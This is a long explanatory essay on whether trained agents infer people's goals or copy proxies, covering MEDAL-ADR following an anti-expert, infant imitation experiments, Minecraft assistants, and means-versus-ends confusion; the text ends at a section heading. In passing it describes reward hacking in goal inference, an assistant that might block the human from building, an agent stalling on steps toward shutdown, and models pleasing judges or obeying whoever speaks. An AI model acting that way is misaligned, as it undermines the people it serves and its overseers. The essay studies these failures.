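Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task. They provisionally treat an agent as capable if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training one from scratch. When the demonstrator is an anti-expert, the agent is meant to notice the penalties, stop following it and discover the right order by exploring.

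MEDAL-ADR probably couldn't find the hidden order on its own. When Bhoopchand and colleagues left it alone for a whole episode, it failed to solve the task. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities in this example as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, and neither is enough to find a hidden order. Perhaps the agent followed the anti-expert because it had no better option.

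It is an open question whether a little tuning would have supplied the missing skill. The agent in the small world progressed from imitating to experimenting, and the preprint suggests that further training could build on MEDAL-ADR's imitation in the same way. But the small world had flat ground and four spheres, so one guess in three is right, while MEDAL-ADR worked in larger, cluttered worlds with five spheres, where one guess in twelve is right. If learning to experiment in those worlds took nearly as long as training a new agent, the anti-expert result would not meet the definition.

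Even so, a lack of exploring skill cannot be the whole explanation. An agent that doesn't know the right order can avoid penalties by standing still, but MEDAL-ADR kept walking into them. The test in which the bot switched to a wrong order halfway is stronger evidence. By then the agent had been following the correct order for 900 steps, and other tests had shown that it could continue such an order from memory once the expert left, so it only needed to carry on. Instead it abandoned an order that was earning points and followed the bot into one that lost them.

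That makes the halfway switch better evidence of a wrong goal than the anti-expert test, although the preprint illustrates it with a single episode, whereas Shah and colleagues ran the anti-expert test 100 times. The argument also has a gap, because the agent had shown that it could act from memory when the bot was gone, but not when the bot was in view and heading somewhere else. A little tuning would probably close this gap, but that is a guess.

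### How far the training set-up explains the result

A sceptic could reply that it is odd to call imitation an unintended goal when the agent did what its makers wanted. They set out to build an imitator, chose a measure of imitation and used it to steer the curriculum.

The reply has some force, but the agent was rewarded only for its own visits to spheres, not for imitation, and Bhoopchand and colleagues themselves describe the result as a case of misgeneralized objectives. The choice of training situations favoured imitation, because experts were always right and worlds became harder whenever the agent relied on the experts heavily enough. The case therefore supports the critics' main claim, that a correct reward can produce a proxy for the intended inference rule. It is weaker evidence that a proxy would survive training designed to remove it.

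In the small world, the agent stopped depending on the expert as training went on, even though the reward did not change. Following was a stage the agent passed through, and MEDAL-ADR's curriculum kept it there. A useful test would pair the experimenting agent with an anti-expert. If it ignored the bot, the failure would look like a product of one curriculum. If it went back to following whenever a bot appeared, then learning to solve the task alone would not have taught it when to distrust a demonstrator.

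### What exactly did it copy?

The paper by Shah and colleagues lists the agent's proxy as imitating the demonstration, while DeepMind's article for general readers describes it as following the red bot. The second description is too narrow, because the agent still repeated the wrong route after the bot had left.

Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that "imitate the demonstration" is ambiguous in another way, because their agent might have memorized either a path through the world or the order of the spheres. To find out which, they suggest moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves but keeping their order the same. An agent that had memorized a path would walk to where the spheres used to be, while one that had memorized the order would go to their new positions.

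The agent probably did not copy every movement. In tests described in the preprint, the researchers added random noise to the expert's movements, which they had not done in training. The agent could identify and remember the right route with up to 30% noise, and with 50% it could still succeed by following the expert. So it had some ability to extract a useful route from a clumsy demonstrator. But a clumsy expert still heads for the right spheres, so an agent needs more trust in the demonstrator to tolerate its errors, and less to cope with an anti-expert.

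Neither kind of memory would have protected the agent from the anti-expert. An agent that stores the order of the spheres has a more abstract rule than one that stores a path, and it would cope better if objects moved. But it would still reproduce a wrong order.

### The proposed fix

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and some whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect it to learn to decide what to learn from whom and when to explore independently, which biologists call selective social learning. The preprint presents this as a hypothesis, and neither version of the work reports a test. Shah and colleagues cite the proposal as an example of more diverse training, an approach they tried on CoinRun. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

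A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why unreliable experts could help. Suppose that 5% of training experts are always wrong, and that an agent following a good expert loses a point at 5% of spheres through its own mistakes. After one penalty, the probability that the expert is a bad one is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 51%.

After two penalties in a row, the probability that the expert is bad is about 95%. An agent that used this information would soon stop following the expert. If training contains no bad experts, the probability starts at zero and stays there, however many points the agent loses.

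An agent that recognizes a bad expert still needs something better to do. Agents that trained alone learned to avoid the spheres, and agents trained with too many bad experts might learn the same thing. Given the four phases, it may be better to start with reliable experts and introduce unreliable ones once the agent can follow and remember.

The curriculum would also need to change, because the transmission score is the same for helpful and harmful imitation. Suppose an anti-expert scores E = −8. An agent that only follows it scores −8 points when the bot stays, −4 when the bot leaves halfway and 0 alone. The minus signs cancel, so the agent's transmission score is 0.75, the same as for following a good expert. An agent that keeps repeating the wrong order after the bot leaves gets a transmission score of 1, the same as for perfect imitation of a good expert, and one that sensibly ignores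 the bot gets 0. A curriculum based on this score would count the first two as successes and make the worlds easier for the third. Using the agent's points instead would avoid this, but Bhoopchand and colleagues had a good reason not to. The highest achievable total falls as the worlds get larger, so a drop in points need not mean that the agent has got worse.

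## Does such an agent copy behaviour or recover the aim behind it?

Bhoopchand and colleagues could not tell whether their agent had memorized a path or the order in which to visit the spheres. Either way it was copying, whereas a good assistant works out what its principal is trying to achieve. Copying and helping can be told apart only when they call for different actions. Psychologists have spent decades devising such situations for infants, and many would also work as tests for trained agents.

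### Four things to learn from a demonstration

Suppose a cook wants a hot meal. A box of crackers blocks the way to the stove, so the cook slides it into a storage area and then lifts a bowl of food onto the stove. Someone watching could learn any of four things:

1. the movements, such as the path of the cook's hand
2. the outcome, which is that the box is in storage and the bowl is on the stove
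3. the intermediate aims, which were to clear the way and to get the bowl onto the heat
4. the final aim, a hot meal

In psychology, imitation means learning someone's actions, and emulation means learning the result of those actions (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2023, *The SocialAI School*). But a result can be an accident or a side effect, so it helps to distinguish it from the aim. Small changes to the scene can show whether an observer has learned the actions, the result or the aim.

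| Question | Change to the scene | If the observer learned the first | If the observer learned the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements or outcome? | The bowl has moved, or the observer has a different body | Repeats a reach that no longer works | Gets the bowl onto the stove another way |
| Outcome or intermediate aim? | The cook drops the bowl on the way to the stove | Puts a bowl on the floor | Puts the bowl on the stove |
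| Intermediate or final aim? | The food is already hot, so heating it is a useless step | Puts the bowl on the stove anyway | Serves the food |

Passing one of these tests rules out one explanation but may leave others. For example, a robot that replays a movement relative to the bowl rather than the room will cope when the bowl is moved, even if it has learned nothing about stoves.

### What infants and children copy

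In the best-known test with a constrained demonstrator, from 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a light box with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while holding a blanket around her shoulders. A week later, 69% of the first group used their own foreheads, against 21% of the second. The usual reading is that the infants considered why she used her head, and that those who saw her hands occupied inferred that she used it only because she had to, so they could use their own hands instead. Twelve-month-olds behaved similarly in another task, in which a barrier either forced the adult's choice of action or left it free.

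Markus Paulus and colleagues later proposed a simpler explanation, which doesn't require infants to reason about the adult's choices. Infants may copy a movement more readily when it matches one they can make themselves. To touch a box with its forehead, an infant has to support itself with its hands on the table, and the adult with free hands had hers on the table too.

In a failed attempt, the outcome differs from the aim. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with each of five toys. With one toy, the adult tried three times to hang a loop on a prong, and each time the loop dropped to the table. The infants then completed the intended actions as often as infants who had watched the adult succeed. In a second experiment, mechanical pincers gripped a dumbbell-shaped toy and slipped off one end, much as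 the adult's hand had done. Infants who watched the pincers were less likely to pull the toy apart than infants who watched the adult. Meltzoff concluded that infants of this age see goals in people's behaviour but not in the movements of objects.

In 1999 Bellagamba and Tomasello repeated the failed-attempt result with 18-month-olds, but 12-month-olds seldom completed the act. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, questioned what the result means. A failed attempt brings the loop right up to the prong, and that alone might suggest to an infant what to do with them. Their first experiment divided forty 19-month-olds among four conditions. In a new condition, infants saw each toy before and after the act, but a screen hid what the adult did. In a second experiment, some infants saw only the relevant parts of the toy touching each other.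 Over the full 20 seconds they had with each toy, both of these groups completed as many acts as infants who had seen a failed attempt or a success. When the researchers counted only the first thing each infant did, the infants who had seen a success completed the act more often.

With so few infants in each condition, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The result shows only that Meltzoff's infants could have relied on the objects rather than on the adult, but that makes a completed act weak evidence of intent inference on its own. Giving a trained agent this test requires the same controls, because an agent might also learn that loops go on prongs.

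Accidents can also separate outcomes from aims. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a set of tasks for children up to 47 months, describes a task in which an adult flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" The lid opens and reveals a fish. Children get a point if they press the button without flapping the lid. This test may also have a shortcut, since a child or an agent could learn to skip whatever comes just before "Whoops!"

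Surprisingly, children sometimes copy a step even when they can see that it does nothing. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which achieved nothing, and then used the stick in an opening at the front. When the box was opaque, both chimpanzees and children copied both steps. When it was transparent, so they could see that the first step was useless, the chimpanzees mostly left it out, but the children kept doing it. Kovač and colleagues describe a similar experiment from 2014, in which four-year-olds copied a pointless action before picking up some rice.

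Children this age copy the adult even though they can tell what the adult is trying to do. One proposal is that they copy to fit in, though psychologists still disagree about this. If so, doing it the adult's way is part of the child's goal. Some principals also care how the dishwasher is loaded, as well as whether it gets loaded. An agent that skips every step it considers useless would serve them badly, so researchers who use this test must decide in advance what the principal wants and reward the agent accordingly.

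Knowing the aim can also help an observer learn the movements. In *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?*, Fagard and colleagues tested whether 70 infants aged 16 months, in five groups of 14, would use a rake to fetch a toy car that was out of reach. Some infants only watched an adult use the rake. Others first saw the adult stretch towards the car and say "I can't get it". According to the editorial *Infants' Understanding and Production of Goal-Directed Actions*, infants were more likely to learn to use a tool when the adult had first shown what she wanted.

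### Choosing whom to copy

The sphere-visiting agent followed an anti-expert, but people are more selective about whom they follow. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, asked 150 British adults to move around an on-screen grid and collect coloured gems worth different numbers of points. Participants first watched two simulated players, one that preferred the gems worth most to the participant and one that had different preferences.

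In the next rounds, 72 of the participants knew what the gems were worth but couldn't see where they were. They could see which way each player went, and 63 of the 72 followed the player who shared their preferences. When the gems were new and their value was unknown, 50 followed that player in one round and 55 in another.

In a harder version of the task, the other 78 participants watched two new players choose among new gems alongside the original two, and one newcomer made the same choices as the player they had reason to trust. The original players then left. In the first round, 52 of the 78 followed the matching newcomer, which suggests that participants sorted players into types. In the second, only 41 did, about as many as expected by chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some people were curious about the gem they hadn't tried. Others may not have been reasoning about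 preferences, since 53 participants mentioned choosing at random when they explained their decisions.

These participants were trying to earn points for themselves, whereas an assistant pursues its principal's goal. But an assistant that watches several people also has to judge whose behaviour is evidence of what its principal wants.

### What trained agents have done with these tests

Kovač and colleagues turned several experiments with children into small grid worlds for AI agents, which they call the SocialAI School. In the imitation test, a scripted partner shows how to use an object to release an apple, eats the apple and resets the room. The agent must then use the object in the same way. If it pushes something it should have toggled, it can't get the apple for the rest of the episode. The researchers trained agents with five kinds of object and tested them with a sixth they had never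 seen, a door.

None of the agents could learn from the partner how to use the door. The one that did best in training largely ignored the partner and memorized, by trial and error, what to do with each of the five objects. This earned full reward as long as no other object appeared, so the agent learned neither to copy the partner nor to infer its aims. Another agent, which received a larger bonus for seeing varied things, paid so much attention to the partner that it didn't master even the familiar objects.

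A test with pointing gave a similar result. Agents used the object that their partner pointed to in 95.2% of episodes with familiar objects, but with two doors they succeeded in only 45.2%, about the rate expected from guessing. They had already learned to open a door when there was only one, but they could not apply the pointing gesture to a new kind of object. These were small agents from 2023, trained with very little variety, so the results illustrate a possible shortcut but are weak evidence of what larger agents would do.

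The cracker box in the opening example comes from a robotics study, *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019). The researchers filmed 96 demonstrations in a mock kitchen, where an object blocked one of the steps. Sometimes the demonstrator's goal included putting that object in a particular place, and sometimes the object was just in the way. Their system compared the object's actual path with the most efficient path for each purpose. If the cook pushes the box further than necessary and straight towards storage, the cook probably meant to store it.

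The system recovered the demonstrator's exact goal 47% of the time, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. A method that treated everything true at the end of the video as part of the goal never recovered it exactly. In a real kitchen, a robot using the inferred goal left a box of sugar alone because it was not in the way there. But the researchers wrote the comparison of paths by hand. Their result shows that the video contained clues to the aim, but a network trained only on reward might not learn to use them.

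Robots can't always copy the actions of a demonstrator with a different body. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in the survey *Learning from Observation* that a slow robot can't repeat the actions of a fast one. Even two robots of the same make can differ if one has a low battery or stands on a slippery floor. Many methods therefore ignore the demonstrator's actions and try to match the states it visited. That can work across different bodies, but it is still a kind of copying, because a demonstrator may spend a long time in states it doesn't want to be in, and the robot would try to match those too.

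Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, address this last problem. Their method, first released in 2025, has three parts:

1. The agent practises without rewards or demonstrations. It picks a state that it has rarely visited and tries to reach it.
2. A second network learns from this practice to guess which state the agent was trying to reach.
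3. When the agent sees a demonstration, the second network guesses the demonstrator's goal and the agent heads for it, with all weights fixed.

If θ is a goal and τ the demonstration, the network should learn to estimate

P(θ|τ) ∝ p(θ) · exp(Σₜ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)) / Z_θ.

Here p(θ) is the probability of the goal before the demonstration, and r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward that someone with that goal would get at step t. Z_θ is larger for goals whose reward is easy to collect, so dividing by it makes time spent in an easily reached state count for less.

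Wantlin and colleagues prove that counting visits can go wrong, using an example with two states. Think of them as rooms. The demonstrator starts in the first room and can either stay or push a door that opens half the time. The second room has no exit. A demonstrator who wants to be in the second room pushes at every step. Suppose each step counts half as much as the one before it, a discount factor γ of 0.5. The first room's share of the total is then

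(1 − γ)/(1 − γ/2) = 0.5/0.75 ≈ 67%.

Treating these shares as rewards implies that the demonstrator prefers the first room, so an imitator trained on those rewards stays there. But a demonstrator who wanted to stay would not have kept pushing the door. In this example the mistake disappears when γ is above 2/3, so the proof shows that counting visits can fail, but not how often.

In simulated tests with a four-legged robot and robot arms, the new method earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward than earlier methods. Its estimate of the goal became sharper as it saw more of a demonstration, so it didn't need to wait for the outcome. Once goals could include speeds, it did well even when the demonstrators had learned to run, jump or flip rather than reach a particular place.

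One reason for caution is that the researchers trained each type of policy with only one random seed and always gave the demonstrator and imitator the same body. The proof that the method infers goals correctly also assumes that the demonstrator pursues goals much as the fully trained agent would, so it is unclear how the method would handle unfamiliar kinds of principal. Finally, the method can identify where a demonstrator is heading but not whether that is its goal or only a step towards something else.

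### When a means looks like an end

Confusing a means with an end can be a serious error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) introduces the problem with an AI assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same either way, but if she likes vegetables better, the assistant should cook them more often, and if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

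Slight confusion about this can make an assistant much less helpful, as Marklund and colleagues show in an example with three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave for the intermediate state succeeds with a small probability ε. In the intermediate state, it loses 1 point per step and can either stay indefinitely or move on to the final state, which earns M points and leads straight back to the common state.

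To put numbers on this, let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The intermediate state is unpleasant but promising, because 100 points are one move away. Its value, which takes future rewards into account, is about 97 points higher than that of the common state. Now suppose that the assistant's estimate of the reward is 97% true reward and 3% value:

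| State | True reward | Value | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 97 | 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 ≈ 1.9 |
| Final | 100 | 99 | 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 99 ≈ 100 |

Going round earns (1.9 + 100)/102, or about 1 point per step, under the inferred reward, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1.9. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The danger arises when people want something that is hard to get repeatedly, and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

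Standard methods for learning rewards from people invite this confusion. They show people pairs of short clips, ask which is better, and assume the answer depends only on what happens in the clips. But people also consider what is likely to happen next. If each clip shows a single step and people judge it partly by the value of the state where it ends, then with unlimited data the learned reward is the value, apart from a constant. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical agent whose user wants it to shut down. If it gets inferred reward for each step towards shutting down, it may keep taking such steps and never finish.

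The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. An agent trained on hidden goals also has some protection because the training program scores it by the true goal rather than by an estimate from people's choices. But if every simulated principal who chooses vegetables in training also enjoys them, an agent that always serves more of what the principal chose would get a perfect score. To penalize that rule, training would need some principals who eat vegetables only for their health, and a healthy ice cream for the agent to offer them.

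## Can it read people unlike its training partners?

An assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables can work out what she wants only if it has some idea of how her wants lead to her choices. The ideal agent acts on P(θ|h) ∝ P(h|θ)p(θ), and the term P(h|θ), called the likelihood, contains that idea. It is the probability that someone with goal θ would behave as the agent has observed. Suppose a person takes actions a₁ to aₙ in situations s₁ to sₙ, and only the person's choices are uncertain. Then

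P(actions | θ) = π_H(a₁|s₁, θ) · π_H(a₂|s₂, θ) · … · π_H(aₙ|sₙ, θ),

where π_H is the person's own policy, the probability of each action given the situation and the goal. A hurried person and a careful one have different policies even when they want the same thing, so the same actions can point to different goals.

### One block, two readings

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with toy blocks. A person and a robot take turns building a shape that only the person knows. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will add one block, and the robot will add the last. The shape is either squat, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or tall, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives the squat shape a 20% probability, and the person puts a block at the side.

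Suppose the robot assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants the squat shape must put the block at the side, so the likelihood is 1. Someone who wants the tall shape could place either block first, so the likelihood is ½. The probability of the squat shape becomes

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top.

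If the robot now assumes that people choose their blocks partly to inform it, it expects anyone who wants the tall shape to put a block on top, a move it could not misread because the squat shape has no block there. The likelihood of the move the person actually made is therefore 1 if they want the squat shape and 0 if they want the tall one. The robot becomes certain that they want the squat shape and puts its own block at the side.

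Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the first robot has a serious defect. If it initially gives the squat shape a probability below 1/3, a person who wants that shape can't get it. Placing a block on top rules the shape out, and placing one at the side gives the robot too little evidence for it. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help. The second robot builds whichever shape the person signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this way of reading people is optimal in games where the person is highly rational, every goal has its own signal, and the person loses nothing by sending it.

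But the second robot relies on people to signal. If 20% of people really do want the squat shape, the pair builds the wrong shape this often:

| What the robot assumes | Person builds as if alone | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| People build as if alone | 20% | 20% |
| People signal | 40% | 0% |

The 40% comes from people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side. They are half of the 80% who want that shape. Earlier researchers had raised similar concerns about robots that treat actions as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result even if its model of them is inaccurate. A person can get either shape, but has to notice how the robot interprets side blocks. The work contains only proofs and a computed example, with no test on people.

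### How training builds in a partner's habits

A network trained on hidden goals receives only rewards for its responses to simulated principals, not an explicit likelihood. The best response to a side block is a block on top if the principals all build as if alone, but another side block if they all signal. Training therefore builds the principals' habits into the weights, along with whatever the network learns about goals. A network trained with one kind of principal could do worse with the other.

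How well a learner infers goals can depend heavily on who demonstrates them. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) paired two simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner. The goals were 35 possible arrangements of three coloured blocks, including stacks and pyramids. For each goal, the learner used its own policy to calculate how probable the teacher's movements would have been if the learner itself had been pursuing that goal.

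One teacher was trained only to reach the goals, while another also earned extra reward in training whenever its goal could be inferred from its movements. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the basic learner identified 31% of the first teacher's goals and 50% of the second's. A learner that had also practised recognizing its own goals from its own movements identified 61% and 69%. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, all four pairings scored between 75% and 85%, so more demonstrations made up for most of the difference. However, the teacher and learner had the same kind of body, which makes one's policy a reasonable guide to the other's, and a robot inferring people's goals this way would not have that advantage.

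### Eight simulated builders

Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft game that allows a more direct test, because they trained assistants with several different models of a human builder. The human sees the goal house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant can't see it. The two players build in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A correct change to a block earns both players 1 point, and a wrong one loses them 1. The houses come from a collection that people had designed freely, and the researchers kept some for testing.

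Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models:

- Two maximize reward. The researchers trained them with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and AlphaZero to build houses as well as possible.
- Three imitate people. They learned from 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses alone or with a human assistant. One model used the solo sessions, one the assisted sessions and one both.
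- Three combine imitation with planning, a method called piKL. Each looks ahead for rewarding actions but stays close to what one of the imitators would do.

The researchers checked how well each model predicted real people's actions and how fast it built. The prediction error below is cross-entropy for people building alone, where lower is better:

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
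|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing models built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitators predicted people well but built too slowly, apparently because their small errors accumulated. Adding planning to the imitators brought their speed close to that of real people and made their predictions only slightly worse.

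The researchers then trained one assistant with each model and tested every assistant with all eight, running 100 episodes for each new pairing. In most pairings, the assistant saved the simulated human some work and the house ended up at least as complete. The assistants trained with reward-maximizing humans did worst, and those trained with the piKL models did best. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to model people as rational, with or without random noise.

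We would expect this if assistants absorb their partners' likelihoods. A builder that maximizes reward rarely misplaces a block, so an assistant trained with it has little reason to treat a block as a possible slip. But those two assistants may instead have had less practice at helping, because a partner that finishes 96% of a house in five minutes leaves little for an assistant to do. The test shows that the choice of training partner matters, but not whether the assistants misread intentions or lacked the skills to help.

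### Sixteen real builders

The study with people used the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all the recordings. Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player, in an order that varied between participants. The imitation-trained assistant had first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions and then to copy a human expert in the assistant's role. Participants did not know which assistant they had.

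On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave the assistance-game assistant an average of 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than when they worked alone. The assistant had never encountered these people or their houses, so its ability to infer a builder's goal carried over to new individuals. But the participants were doing the same job, from the same kind of blueprint, as the five people whose recordings had shaped its training partner.

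### Does a separate goal predictor help?

A network may learn responses without learning goals, and an obvious remedy is to add a part trained only to predict the goal. AssistanceZero, the method used to train this assistant, includes such a goal predictor. For every position in the building space, the goal predictor predicts which block the finished house will have there. It learns from the true goals, and a search procedure uses its predictions to choose actions.

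This assistant built 27% of the house, while four versions trained with PPO built between 0% and 7%. The goal predictor may not explain the gap, because the search was also new. Adding a goal-prediction objective to the best PPO assistant reduced the share of the house it built from 7.2% to 2.8%, and no other PPO version with the objective built more than 2.8%. So learning to predict the goal was not enough, and the network also needed a way to turn its predictions into useful actions. After training, it still built 27% without the search.

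The best PPO version had a different weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded it only for its own blocks, not the human's, to give it a clearer signal. They warn that this could be dangerous, since an assistant might stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the method of inference. They trained a separate network to identify the goal of a demonstration and compared it with the learner that used its own policy as a likelihood. With 100 demonstrations per goal from the clearer teacher, the separate network identified 46% of goals and the learner 69%. With 1,000, the network identified 82% and the learner 85%. The separate network had to learn the link between movements and goals from examples alone, while the learner's policy already modeled that link. The researchers add that their own method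 would be hard to apply to an infinite set of goals, where a separate network could still work.

An assistant with a goal predictor also still depends on its training partner. All eight assistants in the Minecraft comparison had a goal predictor, and those trained with unrealistic humans still did worst. The training labels identify the house the human wanted, but the actions leading up to each label come from the simulated human. The network therefore learns to infer goals from that human's way of building, including anything odd about it.

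### New walkers with the same habits

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) reports results on unfamiliar people that seem more encouraging. Its model predicts which of 24 destinations a simulated pedestrian is heading to. The destinations are of six kinds, such as places to eat, study or exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The model receives ten of the pedestrian's earlier trips, five recent ones and part of the current one. It first estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, a step trained on their true values. It then predicts the destination using only those estimates and the current path.

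The model was trained on 15 pedestrians and tested on others. When it was given the whole current path, its first guess was right for 56.9% of the new pedestrians' trips, compared with 55.6% for the pedestrians it was trained on. Three comparison networks scored between 42.8% and 45.7% on the new pedestrians. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

However, the new pedestrians differed from the old ones only in their preferences. The map and the sets of places they wrongly believed were closed stayed the same, and they all still walked to their destinations by nearly the shortest route. In terms of Bayes' rule, only p(θ) had changed, not P(actions | θ). This is a useful test of whether the model can handle people who want different things, but it doesn't test whether the model can handle people who pursue them differently. In another test, with new combinations of false beliefs,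 the model still scored 55.9% on new pedestrians, but they also walked in the usual way. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that strongly irrational routes would break the link between behaviour and intention that their method depends on.

They also tested a hand-written Bayesian method that assumes people tend to step towards their destination. With 90% of the path visible, it identified 71% of the new pedestrians' destinations, compared with 60% for the network. The gap was much wider with the whole path visible, partly because the network averages over the path and so gives the final point little weight. The hand-written method did well because its likelihood was close to the rule that generated the walks. The same likelihood could make it less accurate for pedestrians who wandered or took detours.

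It is also unclear how much the separate estimates of preferences and beliefs contributed to accuracy. One comparison network learned from the same labels but could bypass its estimates when predicting the destination. It scored lower than the restricted model in the main tests on new pedestrians, at 42.8% with the whole path visible. But in separate runs with five random seeds, it averaged 25% on familiar pedestrians, against 20% for the restricted model. Doering and colleagues therefore claim a different benefit for the estimates, that people can inspect and edit them. For example, when they replaced a pedestrian's inferred preferences with a liking for food, the predicted destination shifted towards places to eat. Changing the inferred beliefs had smaller effects.

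### Learning without being told the goal

Real people don't come with labels that state their goals. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train language models to infer goals without any. The model watches someone act and proposes several possible goals m₁, m₂, … with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, and training rewards it with

R = Σᵢ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first term favours goals that would explain the person's actions, and the second favours goals that were plausible before any actions were seen. The last term rewards spreading the probability over several goals while there is little evidence. Without the last term, a helper in a simulated household sped up the work by 5%, compared with 19% with the full method.

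The plausibility term guards against a new proxy. A model rewarded only for explaining actions can claim that the person wants every object in the house, since that explains reaching for any of them. Zhang and colleagues give this as an example of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The inferred goal would be useless to a helper, even though it fits everything the person does.

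MindZero needs no goal labels, but it does need a source for P(actions | m). In a grid game, the researchers used a planner. They also told the model that the simulated human always fetches the nearer of two objects first, a hint that the untrained comparison models did not get. In the household setting, a much larger language model judged how likely each action was. That model learned about people from a vast amount of text, so its judgments should cover a broader range of people than a model based on one simulated partner would. But where its judgments are wrong, training will reward the wrong hypotheses.

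Zhang and colleagues also tested the method in the household with 12 real people, who did four tasks each. A helper using a small trained model made them 19.7% faster than they were alone, while the same model without the training made them 2.6% faster. The trained model's gain was about the same as with simulated humans, so the likelihood seems to have suited real people too. Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger commercial model, made people 23.4% faster without the training, but the difference between it and the small trained model was not statistically significant. The participants were recruited from one university and did assigned tasks, such as setting a table, so they probably behaved much as the language model would predict.

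### A wrong model or no model?

When an assistant fails with an unfamiliar principal, it may be using the wrong likelihood to estimate what the person wants. Or it may not estimate a goal, having learned only which responses earn reward after which actions. Critics of goal inference can count either as a proxy, but the first is closer to what the designers intended because further evidence can correct it.

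Corrections are one way to tell the two apart. In the Minecraft study, the assistant sometimes built in the wrong place. After the participant broke one or two of the wrong blocks, the assistant broke others. In one example, it had built the walls too high and lowered them after the participant removed a single block. This looks like a changed estimate of the house, but it could also be a habit of removing blocks similar to the one a human has just removed. That habit would have earned reward in training if the simulated builders corrected mistakes this way. Because AssistanceZero has a goal predictor, researchers could check whether the predicted height of the walls changed before the assistant acted.

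Success is informative only if the new principals act on their goals in a new way. Even then, nobody can separate what a person wants from how the person pursues it by watching behaviour alone, without some assumption about people. But an assistant can be unsure about both. Suppose the block-building robot thinks it equally likely that a person signals or builds as if alone. After a side block, the probability of the squat shape is

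(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%,

because someone who wants the tall shape would now start at the side a quarter of the time. The robot has no reason to prefer either block, so it would do well to wait or ask. If it then learns that the person wanted the tall shape, it also learns that this person doesn't signal, and it can read the next side block accordingly. A network that had absorbed the habits of partners who always signal would make the same mistake in every round.

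## Do language models infer intent or use substitutes for it?

The agents described so far learned from programs that sampled a goal, hid it from them and scored them against it. The language models behind today's chatbots instead learn first to predict text, and developers then train them further on people's ratings and on tasks that a program can check. This training usually has no true θ to score against. A rater who prefers one answer to another is judging which served the request better, and can be wrong.

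The comparison holds better once the models are in use. Their weights stay fixed during a conversation, so they must work out from context what someone wants. They must also work out whose wishes count, because their input mixes the developer's instructions, the user's messages and text that tools retrieve from documents or websites. A model could fail much as the imitator did when it followed an anti-expert, by competently pursuing the wrong goal. It might continue a surface pattern, obey whoever is speaking, or please whoever judges the answer.

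### "What's 6?"

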